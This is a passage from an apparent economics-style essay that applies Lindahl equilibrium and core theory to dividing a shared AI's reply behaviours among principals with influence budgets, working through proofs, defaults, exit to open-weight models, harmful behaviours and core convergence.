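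The proof of core membership is much shorter than the proof of existence. It starts from a Lindahl equilibrium with mix x and supposes that some coalition S has an objection z that every member strictly prefers. Let Cᵢ(z) be what z would cost principal i at its own Lindahl prices:

Cᵢ(z) = pᵢ₁z₁ + pᵢ₂z₂ + …

1. For every member of S, Cᵢ(z) is greater than Bᵢ. In a Lindahl equilibrium each principal has the best list that it can afford at its prices. If a member prefers z to x, then z must be too expensive for it.
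2. The members' costs Cᵢ(z) therefore add up to more than Bₛ, their combined budget.
3. If we add the costs Cᵢ(z) of the principals outside S, the sum does not fall, because no price is negative.
4. The costs for all principals together come to at most z₁ + z₂ + …, because the prices for each behavior add up to at most 1.
5. But z₁ + z₂ + … is at most Bₛ, because the coalition has to pay for z out of its own budgets.

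Lines 2 to 5 together imply that Bₛ is smaller than itself, which is impossible. Therefore no such objection exists, and x is in the weak core.

In the health example, suppose that principals 1 and 2 try to improve on their utility of 2/3 by buying 0.7 units of Cautious replies for themselves. At 0.5 a unit, this would cost each of them 0.35, which is more than their individual budgets of 1/3. Their prices for Cautious add up to its full cost of 1, so together they would need 0.7 and have only 0.67. Buying Balanced replies would be even worse, because at Lindahl prices principal 3 pays 0.4 of the cost of each unit and they pay 0.6, but if they left they would have to pay all of it.

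Line 3 depends on the premise that prices are not negative. Suppose that a behavior helps principal 1 and harms principal 2. For both to want the same amount of it, principal 2's price might have to be −0.2 a unit, to compensate it for the harm, while principal 1 pays 1.2. If principal 1 acts alone and owes principal 2 nothing, it pays only 1. It may then do better by leaving, so the Lindahl outcome could be outside the core.

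*Returns to scale are constant.* Line 4 assumes that a unit of the good costs the same however much people buy. In the earlier case, where x tanks of spray cost x² dollars, the personal prices at 10 tanks add up to $20 a tank. At those prices 5 tanks would cost the homeowners $100 in total, but a coalition that ordered only 5 tanks would pay $25. Because the prices overstate the cost of a small objection, the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. Florenzano and del Mercato allow for rising costs by letting a coalition's members use a firm's technology only in proportion to the shares they own in the firm. In the fixed-total model every unit of every behavior takes one unit of the total, so the premise holds by construction.

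*A coalition uses only what it funds.* Line 5 compares the coalition's plan only with the coalition's own budgets. Anything that outsiders go on funding neither benefits nor harms the coalition. Of the three premises, this is the hardest to match to an AI, because principals who object would still share the AI with the others.

The proof doesn't use the linear formula for utility. Line 1 relies only on each principal having chosen the best list within its budget. So Fain and colleagues state the result for a wider class of utilities, including ones that rise more and more slowly as funding grows, and describe their proof as a trivial adaptation of Foley's.

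The proof also works whether or not a principal may consider buying 5/3 units of a behavior, the option that separates Kroer and Peters's definition from Gul and Pesendorfer's. The objection z costs at most Bₛ, which is never more than the total, so line 1 only compares x with lists that would fit into a real mix. The looser definition is therefore enough to guarantee the weak core. Every mix between 1/6 and 4/9 Cautious is an equilibrium under that definition, so all of them must pass the test we worked through earlier, coalition by coalition.

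### When a principal places no value on a behavior

The proof covers objections that make every member strictly better off. To show that x is in the core, we must also rule out objections that leave some members only as well off as before, and line 1 can fail for those members. The utility-maximization condition implies that anything better than x costs more than the budget, but it doesn't rule out something equally good costing less.

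A list that gives a principal the same utility as x usually must cost at least as much as x. If a cheaper list gave the same utility, the principal could spend the savings on more of something it values and end up better off than with x, which contradicts the equilibrium. This argument holds only if the principal has something left that is worth buying, and caps and zero values together can leave it with nothing.

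In Kroer and Peters's example of the two people with budgets of 0.5 each, there is an equilibrium where neither pays for the other's project. The first person's project is at its cap of 0.25, the second person's gets 0.5, and a quarter of the combined budget is left over. The two can form a coalition and propose 0.25 and 0.75 instead, which costs exactly their combined budget of 1. The second person gains and the first is unaffected, so the equilibrium outcome is outside the core. It is still in the weak core, because nothing could make the first person better off.

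Each person here pays a price of 1 for their own project and 0 for the other's. At these prices the new plan would cost the first person 0.25, half of her budget, and the second person 0.75. These costs add up to 1, which equals the combined budget, but line 2 of the proof requires the total to be greater than the budget.

Kroer and Peters give two conditions that together ensure the equilibrium is in the core. The equilibrium must be *zero-respecting*, meaning that nobody pays toward a funded good that they value at zero. The problem must also be *cap-sufficient*. This holds if, for each person, the caps on the goods she likes add up to at least the combined budgets of everyone who likes any of those goods, herself included. When both conditions hold, everyone spends their full budget and the whole total goes to goods. In the example, the first person likes only a good with a cap of 0.25,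 which is less than her own budget of 0.5, so the problem is not cap-sufficient.

The second condition always holds when there are no caps. It also holds if all values are above zero and the caps together leave room for the total. The health example has zero values but no caps, and no principal pays for a behavior it values at zero. The Lindahl mix is therefore in the core as well as the weak core, which agrees with the direct calculation. Caps matter for AI because a developer may well want to limit how often a model behaves in some way.

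Lindahl outcomes can change a lot when a very small value becomes zero. If each of the two people put any positive value on the other's project, however small, every Lindahl equilibrium would give the uncapped project at least 0.75. If both values were zero, the equilibrium in which nobody pays for a project they don't value would give it 0.5. Developers who rounded principals' small reported values down to zero could therefore leave a quarter of the total idle, even though nobody wanted that.

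### What a single principal is guaranteed

A coalition may have just one member. For such a coalition, core membership means that principal i does at least as well in the Lindahl mix as with any list that it could pay for alone. If there are no caps, its best plan is to spend its whole budget on its favorite behavior, so

uᵢ(x) ≥ Bᵢ × (the largest of i's values)

Fain and colleagues call this property the sharing incentive. It also holds in the weak core, because the two kinds of objection are the same for a coalition of one. In the health example, it guarantees each principal at least 1/3. Principals 1 and 2 get 2/3 and principal 3 gets 1/2, so all three get more than the guarantee.

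The guarantee shrinks as the number of principals grows. If a million people have equal influence budgets, each is guaranteed a millionth of the utility she would get from an AI that always did what she likes best, which she could hardly distinguish from nothing.

The weak core guarantees more to a group with shared values than to one person. Suppose that 100,000 of the million have identical values. Together they could direct a tenth of the mix to their favorite behavior, and because they agree, an objection that helps one of them helps them all. A mix in the weak core must therefore give each of them at least a tenth of the utility that she would get from her favorite behavior alone. The same reasoning protects the smaller of two nearly equal groups when there are two options and each group values only a different one, a case that Fain and colleagues call the tyranny of the majority.

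The core guarantees less to a group with mixed preferences, because one member who would lose is enough to stop an objection. In the mix with 4/9 Cautious replies, principal 3 has a utility of 1/3. If principals 2 and 3 spent their combined budget of 2/3 on Balanced, principal 3's utility would rise to 0.4, but principal 2's would fall from 7/9 to 0.4. Principal 2 therefore has no reason to join, and the mix stays in the core. Principal 3 gets a larger share of the gain at the Lindahl end of the range, but the core does not guarantee it one.

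## What the theorem assumes about starting influence, leaving and harm

In the core, each principal gets at least as much as it could get with its own influence budget, so a small budget guarantees little. Foley's theorem takes the budgets as given, and its proof works whether or not they are fair. If principal 3 had only 1% of the influence over the health AI, the Lindahl mix would have 97.5% Cautious replies and give principal 3 a utility of 0.015. The mix would still be in the core, because principal 3 could get only 0.01 by itself.

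The theorem also assumes that a coalition loses everything the others provide if it leaves, and that no behavior harms anyone. Both assumptions are doubtful for a shared AI.

### Who starts with how much influence

In Kroer and Peters's model, a budget can be a weight assigned to a person or an endowment the person already has. They discuss donor coordination, for example, where donors pool their money and vote on how to divide it among charities. A donor's budget can then be the amount she put in.

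Principals don't come to a shared AI with budgets, so someone has to assign them. The budgets could be equal, or they could depend on how many people each principal represents or how much it pays. To compare these options, suppose the three principals in the health example are groups of users. Groups 1 and 2 each have 45% of the users and pay a quarter of the fees. Group 3, which consists of clinics, has 10% of the users and pays half of the fees.

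If budgets follow population, principals 1 and 2 have 0.45 each and principal 3 has 0.1. The Lindahl prices are the same as with equal budgets. Principal 3 pays 0.4 for a unit of Balanced, so its budget of 0.1 buys a quarter of a unit, and the other three-quarters of the replies are Cautious. Principals 1 and 2 each pay 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.45, which is their whole budget.

If money determines the budgets, principal 3 has a budget of 0.5. At a price of 0.4 it could pay for 1.25 units of Balanced, but a mix can contain at most 1 unit, so the prices have to change. In the new equilibrium all replies are Balanced, and principals 1, 2 and 3 pay 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of the cost.

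| Basis for budgets | Budgets of principals 1, 2 and 3 | Lindahl mix | Utility of principals 1 and 2 | Utility of principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6 Cautious, 5/6 Balanced | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Population | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 3/4 Cautious, 1/4 Balanced | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Money paid | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | Balanced only | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Principal 3's utility is four times as high when budgets are based on money as when they are based on population. Each of the three mixes is a Lindahl outcome and is in the core for its own budgets, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

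Equal budgets are less neutral than they seem, because each group's share depends on what counts as one principal. If the developer treated groups 1 and 2 as a single principal, there would be two budgets of 1/2, and the AI would give only Balanced replies. The same would happen if group 3 registered as two principals, since it would then hold two of four equal budgets. Setting budgets by population avoids this problem, because splitting a group in two does not change the number of people in it.

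Population shares are harder to find out, though. Kim and colleagues estimate them from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. These comparisons can't fully determine the shares, because two populations with different shares of first choices can produce the same results, so their method works with the range of shares that fit the data. The estimated shares are also those of the evaluators, who may not resemble the AI's users, let alone the other people it affects.

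Giving a group influence in proportion to its size is also different from giving its favorite behavior that share of the replies, which is what the strictest version of Kim and colleagues' requirement does. With three groups of equal size, that version would produce the simple division into 2/3 Cautious and 1/3 Frank replies, to which all three principals object. As Kim and colleagues note, their requirement depends only on each group's first choice. Influence budgets let a group put influence toward its second choice when others will contribute too.

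Setting budgets by how much people pay gives no influence to people without an account, even over behaviors that affect them. Subscribers also differ from donors because they already receive a service for their fee. The best argument for considering payment is that customers who pay a lot and have little say may switch to another AI.

### Leaving for a separate AI

Homeowners who leave an agreement about spraying can buy spray with their own money, but a principal can't use its influence budget outside the shared AI, so its objection to a mix carries no threat. The objection only tests whether the mix is worth at least as much to the principal as its own share of the AI would be, and in this sense the core is a standard of fairness.

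In practice, a principal leaves by using a separate AI, whose replies can all be of the kind it likes best. Let q be the value of a reply from the separate AI relative to the same kind of reply from the shared one, net of the cost of building, adapting and running the separate AI. Principal 3 would get a utility of q from Frank replies, so it would leave the Lindahl mix if q were above 1/2. Principals 1 and 2 would leave if q were above 2/3.

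If q is above 0.6, no mix can keep all three principals. The combined value of a unit to principals 1 and 3 is 1 for Cautious, 1.2 for Balanced and 1 for Frank. Their utilities from any mix therefore add up to at most 1.2, so at least one of them gets 0.6 or less. This means a mix can be in the core and still fail to keep all three principals.

Very few principals could train an AI from scratch, but anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

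Other estimates vary with the task and the method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities. It also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, where open models were about seven months behind. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model, but warns that the index tests models in simple setups, such as running coding models without the tools they trained with.

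These estimates are in months of progress, not money, so they do not give a value for q. A principal that leaves must also pay to adapt the model, run it and check that it is safe. Running it need not be expensive, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. For ordinary health questions, a model four months behind may be almost as good, and q could then be well above 2/3. For work that needs the strongest model available, q is probably lower. The threat to leave is therefore real for many uses, and its strength varies between principals in a way that influence budgets do not reflect.

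### Leaving and still benefiting

A principal who leaves for a separate AI is still exposed to the effects of the one they left, but Foley's proof leaves those effects out. The lake example shows how much this omission matters.

Suppose that Eve stops paying and the other four homeowners buy the amount that is best for the four of them. With x tanks, one more is worth 102 − 4x dollars to them, which equals the $40 cost at 15.5 tanks. Eve can't avoid benefiting from this spray, which is worth about $159 a week to her and costs her nothing. At Lindahl prices she gains only $128. If Amy left instead, the others would buy 12.5 tanks and she would gain about $297 rather than $128. Bev, Cat and Dee would also each do better by being the only one to leave.

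Nobody has an objection to the Lindahl outcome, but each of the five homeowners would rather let the other four pay. If they all refused to pay, they would be back to no spray. They therefore need a way to make each other pay, which Foley's theorem does not provide.

The problem also affects who gains from moving to Lindahl prices. *Lindahl Equilibrium Versus Voluntary Contribution to a Public Good* (Buchholz, Cornes and Peters, 2006) compares Lindahl equilibrium with a fund to which people give as much or as little as they like. Rich people generally prefer the Lindahl outcome, but if nobody can make side payments, some others may prefer the voluntary fund, because the rich tend to pay for most of it and poorer people benefit without giving much. Everyone gains from Lindahl prices if incomes are not too unequal, or if the economy contains enough copies of each person. A poor person who loses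 from the change still has no objection in Foley's sense, because such an objection must be a plan she could pay for on her own.

With a shared AI, protection against dangerous uses is the clearest benefit that leavers keep, even if they stop contributing to its safety testing.

A principal can also gain by withdrawing in the fixed-total model. Suppose the developer lets each principal withdraw its budget and choose that share of the shared AI's replies itself. Principal 1 withdraws and makes its third Cautious. Principals 2 and 3 have equal budgets and opposite favorites, so if they divide the remaining two-thirds at Lindahl prices, ignoring principal 1's part, they choose Balanced for all of it. Principal 1 still benefits from every reply, so its utility rises from 0.67 to 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.73, while principal 3's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The Lindahl mix is in the core, but it would not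 be stable if principals could withdraw in this way.

Leavers can also harm the people who stay. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A group that leaves a shared AI and runs such a model need not follow the rules that the remaining users have agreed on, and it could attack those users' browsers.

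### When a behavior harms one principal

So far in the health example, no behavior has had a negative value for any principal. Suppose now that principal 3 represents patients who put off treatment when they get vague answers, and that it values Cautious at −0.5. The other values stay the same. The *default*, which is what happens if the principals don't agree on a mix, is to have no AI, and it is worth 0 to everyone. Principal 3 would therefore rather have no AI than one that is always cautious.

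This example has no equilibrium if prices must be zero or more, as Kroer and Peters require. At any price of zero or more, principal 3 would prefer a list without Cautious, so the mix could not contain Cautious. But without it, principals 1 and 2 each have a utility of at most 0.6. Each would want to switch to Cautious unless their price for it were at least (1/3 × 1)/0.6 = 5/9. These two prices add up to at least 10/9, but the prices for a behavior may not add up to more than 1.

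If we allow negative prices, there is an equilibrium in which all replies are Balanced. Each principal has a utility of 0.6, and the formula for prices gives:

| | Price of Cautious | Price of Balanced | Price of Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Principal 2 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Principal 3 | −5/18 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Sum of prices | 5/6 | 1 | 5/9 |

Principal 3's price of −5/18 means it would need compensation of 5/18 for each unit of Cautious. Principals 1 and 2 would have to cover this compensation and the unit's cost of 1, about 1.28 in total, to get a unit into the mix, but they would pay only 10/9, or about 1.11. Cautious therefore stays out, and nobody receives any compensation.

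If principals 1 and 2 leave, they owe principal 3 no compensation. Their combined budget then buys 2/3 of a unit of Cautious, which gives each of them a utility of 2/3 instead of 0.6. They therefore have an objection, so the Lindahl mix is not even in the weak core.

The proof of Foley's theorem fails at line 3. For this objection, the five lines become:

1. At Lindahl prices, 2/3 of a unit of Cautious would cost principals 1 and 2 about 0.37 each, which is more than their budgets of 0.33.
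2. Together it would cost them 0.74, which is more than their combined budget of 0.67.
3. Adding principal 3's cost should not reduce the sum. But its cost is −5/18 × 2/3, or about −0.19, and the sum falls to 0.56.
4. The costs for all three principals together, 0.56, are no more than the size of the plan, 0.67.
5. The size of the plan is no more than the combined budget of principals 1 and 2.

Every line except line 3 is still true. Without line 3, the proof can't connect the 0.74 in line 2 with the 0.67 in line 4, so there is no contradiction.

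The core consists of the mixes with between 1/6 and 8/33 (about 24%) Cautious replies and the rest Balanced. Principals 1 and 2 object to any mix with less Cautious, and principal 3 objects to any mix with more, because it can get a utility of 1/3 by spending its own budget on Frank. So in this example the harmed principal does better under the Lindahl mix than in the core. If principals 1 and 2 carried out their plan and principal 3 spent its third on Frank, principal 3's utility would drop from 0.6 to 0, a loss that the definition of an objection does not count.

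Whether this counts against the Lindahl mix depends on whether a coalition should be free to harm the people it leaves. Bergstrom and Rader examine this with two people who each enjoy an activity that distresses the other. If they do the activity in amounts y₁ and y₂, their utilities are

u₁ = y₁ − ½y₂² and u₂ = y₂ − ½y₁²

Person 1 can do at most 3 units and person 2 at most 2. In the only Lindahl equilibrium, each does 1 unit, has a utility of ½, and faces a price of −1 for the other's activity.

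Bergstrom and Rader test this outcome with the *α-core*, in which a coalition may object only if its plan helps its members whatever everyone else does in response. Person 1 can do 3 units and, even if person 2 responds with the maximum of 2, get a utility of 3 − ½ × 4 = 1. That is more than the ½ person 1 gets in the Lindahl outcome, so person 1 blocks it. Person 2 could end up with 2 − ½ × 9 = −2.5. Person 1 can block the outcome because person 1 can do more damage than person 2 can do in return. Bergstrom and Rader prove that the Lindahl outcome is in the α-core if coalitions cannot impose more harm than occurs in the equilibrium.

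A similar restriction would protect the Lindahl mix in the health example. Principals 1 and 2 could not propose any Cautious replies, and with 2/3 of the influence on Balanced they would get only 0.4 each.

In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues study the extreme case in which every option is a burden, such as when a region has to choose where to put a landfill. They argue that the usual core makes no sense in this case, because a coalition with a third of the influence could propose a third of a landfill, or none, and would always prefer that to a whole one.

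One of their replacements, the *bounded-externality core*, makes it harder for a coalition to object if its plan hurts outsiders. Suppose two of three people form a coalition. If their plan leaves the third person's cost unchanged, it only has to reduce one member's cost without raising the other's. If it doubles the third person's cost, the two members must at least halve their own. If it frees the third person from any cost, the members can each bear up to one and a half times as much as before and still object, because they have taken on the whole cost. The definition covers only costs, so it doesn't directly apply to the health example, where most values are positive.

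Cookson and colleagues found "essentially no literature" on Lindahl equilibria for public bads, but at least one earlier paper covers them. In *Cournot-Nash and Lindahl equilibria in pure public “bad” economies*, Shitovitz and Spiegel (2003) define Lindahl prices for something like pollution in an economy with one private good. They find that pollution in the Lindahl outcome shrinks toward zero as the economy becomes large. This is plausible if each polluter has to compensate everyone who breathes the air. An AI behavior that benefits one user and slightly harms everybody else would probably disappear from the mix in the same way.

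### The default

In the last example, principal 3's value of −0.5 for Cautious meant that Cautious was worse for principal 3 than the default. The negative values in such an example depend on the default, and so does the Lindahl mix.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model of collective choice explicitly includes the default as a disagreement outcome, which is worth 0 to every member and has a price of 0. A member who buys a 60% chance of one alternative and nothing else leaves a 40% chance of disagreement. An imagined firm then selects the lottery that brings in the most money. The chances it gives to the alternatives must add up to 1, so the group never ends up with disagreement in equilibrium. If a member likes several lotteries equally well, she must choose the cheapest. This prevents a member who already has the best she can get from spending her leftover tokens on something she doesn't value.

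Gul and Pesendorfer assume that no alternative is worth less than 0 to anyone. This is reasonable in their example of a town that must choose between two projects. The status quo there is to build neither, and each inhabitant is indifferent between the status quo and the project she doesn't support. The outside option is what happens if the whole group fails to agree, whereas an objection in the core is what some members could do without the rest.

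The health example doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption because it includes a value of −0.5. We could make it fit by adding 0.5 to each of principal 3's values, so that Cautious is worth 0, Balanced 1.1 and Frank 1.5. If we also added 0.5 to the value of the default, nothing would change, because principal 3 would still lose 0.5 by moving from the default to Cautious. But if the default stays at 0, we are assuming that principal 3 is as badly off without an agreement as with an AI that is always cautious.

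With the shifted values, the Lindahl mix has 1/6 Cautious and 5/6 Balanced replies, the same as in the original example, where Cautious was worth nothing to principal 3. On the unshifted scale, principal 3's utility is now 0.42 instead of 0.6. The shift turned the harm into a lack of benefit, and principal 3's price for Cautious went from −5/18 to 0.

Another possible default is the AI that people already have. Suppose it always gives Cautious replies. Principals 1 and 2 then start from their maximum utility of 1, and any change would make them worse off. There is no mix that all three principals prefer to the default, so the AI stays as it is.

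| Default | Resulting mix | Utility of principals 1 and 2 | Utility of principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Balanced only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Each principal's least favorite behavior | 1/6 Cautious, 5/6 Balanced | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| The current AI, which is always cautious | Cautious only | 1 | −0.5 |

The second default looks odd, because the least favorite behavior is Frank for principals 1 and 2 and Cautious for principal 3, and the AI can't always give both. Cookson and colleagues offer a justification for it. In their *completion core*, a coalition that leaves directs its share of the outcome, and each member assumes that the others will use the rest in the way that is worst for her. If B is the coalition's share of the influence, u(z) a member's utility if the AI followed the coalition's plan all the time, and m her utility from her least favorite behavior, she prefers the plan to the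 mix x if

B × u(z) + (1 − B) × m > u(x)

Subtracting m from both sides gives

B × (u(z) − m) > u(x) − m

This is the ordinary test for an objection, with utility measured from the least favorite behavior. The two ideas therefore give the same core. They also share a pessimistic assumption that hurts principal 3 a lot. If principal 3 puts its third on Frank and expects the other two-thirds to be Cautious, it can count on a utility of only 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0. If the default were no AI, it could count on 1/3.

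Lindahl prices can also be defined directly for burdens, so that each person must bear at least her share of the total burden, valued at her own prices. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) gives an example of how this can be unfair. Two people mind only option A, and a third minds only option B. If everyone has to bear some burden, the unique Lindahl outcome picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The third person gets full credit for enduring B, but the other two split the credit for enduring A, so they must endure it twice as often. If ten people minded A and one minded B, A would have probability 10/11. In the three-person example, measuring from each person's worst option instead gives A a probability of 1/3, which is what would result if each person assigned a third of the probability to the option she doesn't mind.

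Sometimes every Lindahl outcome for burdens spares one person entirely. In another of the paper's examples, one option gives two people burdens of 1 and 2, and the other gives them burdens of 0 and 3. The only Lindahl outcome is to choose the second option every time, so the person with the larger burden under both options bears all of it.

The developer usually chooses the default for a shared AI, since it can withhold a model, keep an old one running or release a new one without asking anybody. If the existing model is the default, the principals who like it best can block any change, however small their influence budgets.

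## Why the core stays large as the population grows

The core in the health example is wide, allowing any share of Cautious replies between 1/6 and 4/9. But that example has only three principals, and an AI can have millions of users. In ordinary markets, the core narrows as more people join, until only the market outcome remains. If it narrowed the same way for public goods, a large population would end up at the Lindahl outcome without anyone having to select it.

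### Copying an economy of private goods

Francis Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that bargaining power disappears in large markets, and Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a version of this in 1963. *The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies* (Barman and Echenique, 2019) restates their result. The original economy has a few types of people who each own some goods, and the n-th *replica economy* contains n identical copies of each type. As n grows, the core approaches the set of market outcomes, in which everyone trades as much as she likes at fixed prices.

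For example, suppose a baker owns 1 unit of bread, a winemaker owns 1 unit of wine, and each has the utility √(bread × wine). In the market outcome, they swap half a unit of bread for half a unit of wine, and each has a utility of 1/2. In any efficient division, the baker gets a share a of both goods and the winemaker gets 1 − a, and these shares are also their utilities. With only these two people, the core contains all of these divisions, because each would have a utility of 0 without trading.

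If a second baker and a second winemaker join, two bakers and one winemaker can form a coalition with 2 units of bread and 1 of wine, and their utilities can sum to at most √2, or about 1.41. Under the existing division their utilities sum to 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a, so they object if a is below about 0.41. Similarly, two winemakers and one baker object if a is above about 0.59. With n bakers and n winemakers, the strongest coalitions contain everybody except one person.

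| Copies of each type | Baker's share of both goods in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

A coalition that excludes a winemaker loses her wine but keeps the bread she would have received. If she was getting more than her wine was worth to the others, they are better off without her. In a large market this keeps everyone close to the market outcome, and the core gives identical people the same amount.

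Barman and Echenique add that if utilities are suitably curved, coalitions up to a certain size are enough to push the result close to the market outcome. That size depends on the number of types, the number of goods and how close the result must be, but not on the size of the population.

### Muench's example and Foley's explanation

A core convergence theorem for public goods would give Lindahl equilibrium the same foundation that market equilibrium has. Allouch (2010), in *A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy*, describes attempts to prove one and concludes that convergence is the exception.

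Robert Aumann showed in 1964 that the core and the market outcomes are the same in a private-goods economy with a continuum of people, meaning so many that each one is negligible. Muench (1972), in *The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy*, gave the best-known counterexample to a counterpart of this result for public goods. According to Conley (1992), in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*, Muench proved that the core of a continuum economy with a public good need not equal the set of Lindahl outcomes.

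Conley doubts that a continuum is the right model here, because each person's private consumption is infinitely small next to the public good. That makes it hard to tell which large but finite economy the model describes, so he uses replica economies instead. But Conley and Allouch list other counterexamples from the 1970s besides Muench's, and Allouch adds one from 2007.

Foley pointed out in 1970 that the core need not shrink as the population grows. According to Takahashi, Foley's reason was that a coalition acting on its own gives up the public goods that everyone else would have paid for, and it gives up more when it leaves out more people.

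### A model with n identical people

We can measure this loss in a model with n people who each have 1 unit of money. Each can keep her money or put it toward a public good that costs 1 per unit. Her utility is the amount she keeps times g, the amount of the public good.

A coalition of s people has s units of money. If it spends g on the public good, its members keep s − g in total and their utilities sum to (s − g)g. This sum is largest, at s²/4, when the coalition spends half its money. The coalition can divide that total among its members in any way by choosing how much money each keeps. It therefore has an objection exactly when its members' present utilities sum to less than s²/4.

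At the Lindahl outcome, everyone pays 1/n per unit. With this utility function, a person spends half of her money at any price, so everyone asks for n/2 units. Each person keeps the other half of her money and has a utility of n/4.

The core also contains much less equal outcomes. Number the people from 1 to n, keep the public good at n/2, and let person k keep (2k − 1)/(2n). Person 1 keeps the least and person n the most. The first s people together keep

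(1 + 3 + … + (2s − 1))/(2n) = s²/(2n)

because the first s odd numbers add up to s². Multiplying by n/2 units of the public good gives s²/4, exactly what these s people could get by themselves. Any other group of s people keeps at least as much. So no coalition has an objection. All n people together keep n/2, which is what remains after they pay for the public good, so the plan is also affordable.

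| | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of the public good | 5 | 50 |
| Everyone keeps, at the Lindahl outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone's utility, at the Lindahl outcome | 2.5 | 25 |
| Person 1 keeps, in the unequal outcome | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Person 1's utility | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The last person keeps | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| The last person's utility | 4.75 | 49.75 |

The core widens as the population grows. Although these people are identical, with 10 of them the luckiest can have 19 times the utility of the unluckiest, and with 100 the ratio is 199. Person 1 pays almost everything she has and gets a utility of 0.25, the same as if she lived alone and bought half a unit for herself.

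The core stays large because a coalition of s people can secure a total utility of only s²/4. Half of the population can therefore secure only a quarter of the total utility, and a tenth can secure only a hundredth. By contrast, half of the bakers and half of the winemakers in the bread-and-wine economy can secure half of the total utility by trading among themselves. Small coalitions, which Barman and Echenique found sufficient for private goods, therefore have almost no power here. In a population of a million, ten people have an objection only if together they keep less than 0.00005 of their ten units.

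### Copying the principals of the health example

In the fixed-total model, copying everyone leaves the core unchanged. For example, the core stays the same if 1,000 identical copies replace each of the three principals and split its influence budget of 1/3 equally, so that the AI has 3,000 principals with a budget of 1/3000 each.

Suppose some coalition of these 3,000 has an objection z to a mix x. We can add the other copies of each principal it includes. They have the same values, so they also prefer z to x. They also bring their budgets, and z costs no more than before because one mix serves any number of people, so the enlarged coalition can still pay for z. It has the same budget and preferences as a coalition of the original principals, so that original coalition also had an objection to x.

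Conversely, if some of the original principals have an objection, all of their copies together have it too. The 3,000 principals therefore have the same core as the original three. The argument doesn't depend on the number 1,000 or the linear utility formula, and it also works for the weak core.

The core of a market shrinks as the population grows because coalitions can include different numbers of each type of trader. A group of bakers and winemakers can gain by leaving out one winemaker, since she would want some of their bread. When the shared good is an AI's mix of behaviors, including another copy of a principal takes nothing from the others, so a coalition never gains by leaving her out.

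Copying everyone equally does not favor the Lindahl mix over the other mixes. Growth that changes the proportions between the types can still move the core, as changing the budgets did in the previous section. This could happen if the AI attracted many more people like principal 3.

### Nikaido's proof in a triangle

With private money, members of a coalition can pay different amounts, so the argument needs one more step. Takahashi uses a diagram called the Kolm triangle to redraw a proof that the economist Nikaido published in 1976. The triangle is equilateral, and its height is the total money of two people, A and B. From any point inside it, the distances to the three sides add up to the height, so they can represent what A keeps, what B keeps and how much they spend on the public good.

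With two people in the model above, the triangle has a height of 2, and the core includes the point where A keeps 0.25, B keeps 0.75 and the public good gets 1. Copying both people doubles the triangle's height. Each A still keeps 0.25 and each B still keeps 0.75, but there are now 2 units of the public good, so each A has a utility of 0.5 and each B has 1.5.

The two A's and one of the B's could not do better alone. Their utilities sum to 2.5 in the full group, but with only 3 units of money among them, they could reach at most 3²/4 = 2.25 by themselves. Adding the second B raises the maximum to 4, and the second B gets only 1.5 of it, which leaves 2.5 for the other three.

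The general argument resembles the one for the health example. If the members of a type contribute money in the coalition's plan, the coalition should invite the remaining copies on the same terms, since their money adds to the public good. If the members of a type receive a subsidy, the others should drop them all. Either way, the original two people could have carried out the resulting plan on a smaller scale. Since the outcome was in their core, no such plan exists.

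This step from n pairs back to one pair relies on an assumption about tastes, which Takahashi takes from Nikaido. If someone prefers one combination of private money and public good to another, she must still prefer it when the amount of the public good in each is multiplied by the same number. The assumption holds when utility is private money times the public good, but it fails for someone who eventually has enough of the public good.

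Nikaido showed that copying everyone in the population removes none of the original core outcomes. Copying can also add outcomes in which identical people pay different amounts. For example, with two A's and two B's, the four people can keep 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

### When the core does converge

Conley looked for preferences under which the core converges to the Lindahl outcomes. By his definition, the core converges if the proportion of people whose payments differ from their Lindahl payments by more than some fixed amount, however small, goes to zero as the economy grows.

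His first condition is *asymptotic satiation*. It holds when the private consumption a person would give up to have the full amount of the public good, rather than a fixed fraction of it such as half, goes to zero as the amount grows. Conley's example is cable television. Someone with ten channels might pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand would hardly notice another thousand. The utility function x − e⁻ʸ, where x is private consumption and y is the amount of the public good, meets the condition.

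If everyone's preferences are like this, a moderately large coalition can buy nearly all of the benefit by itself, so the rest of the population can no longer overcharge it by much.

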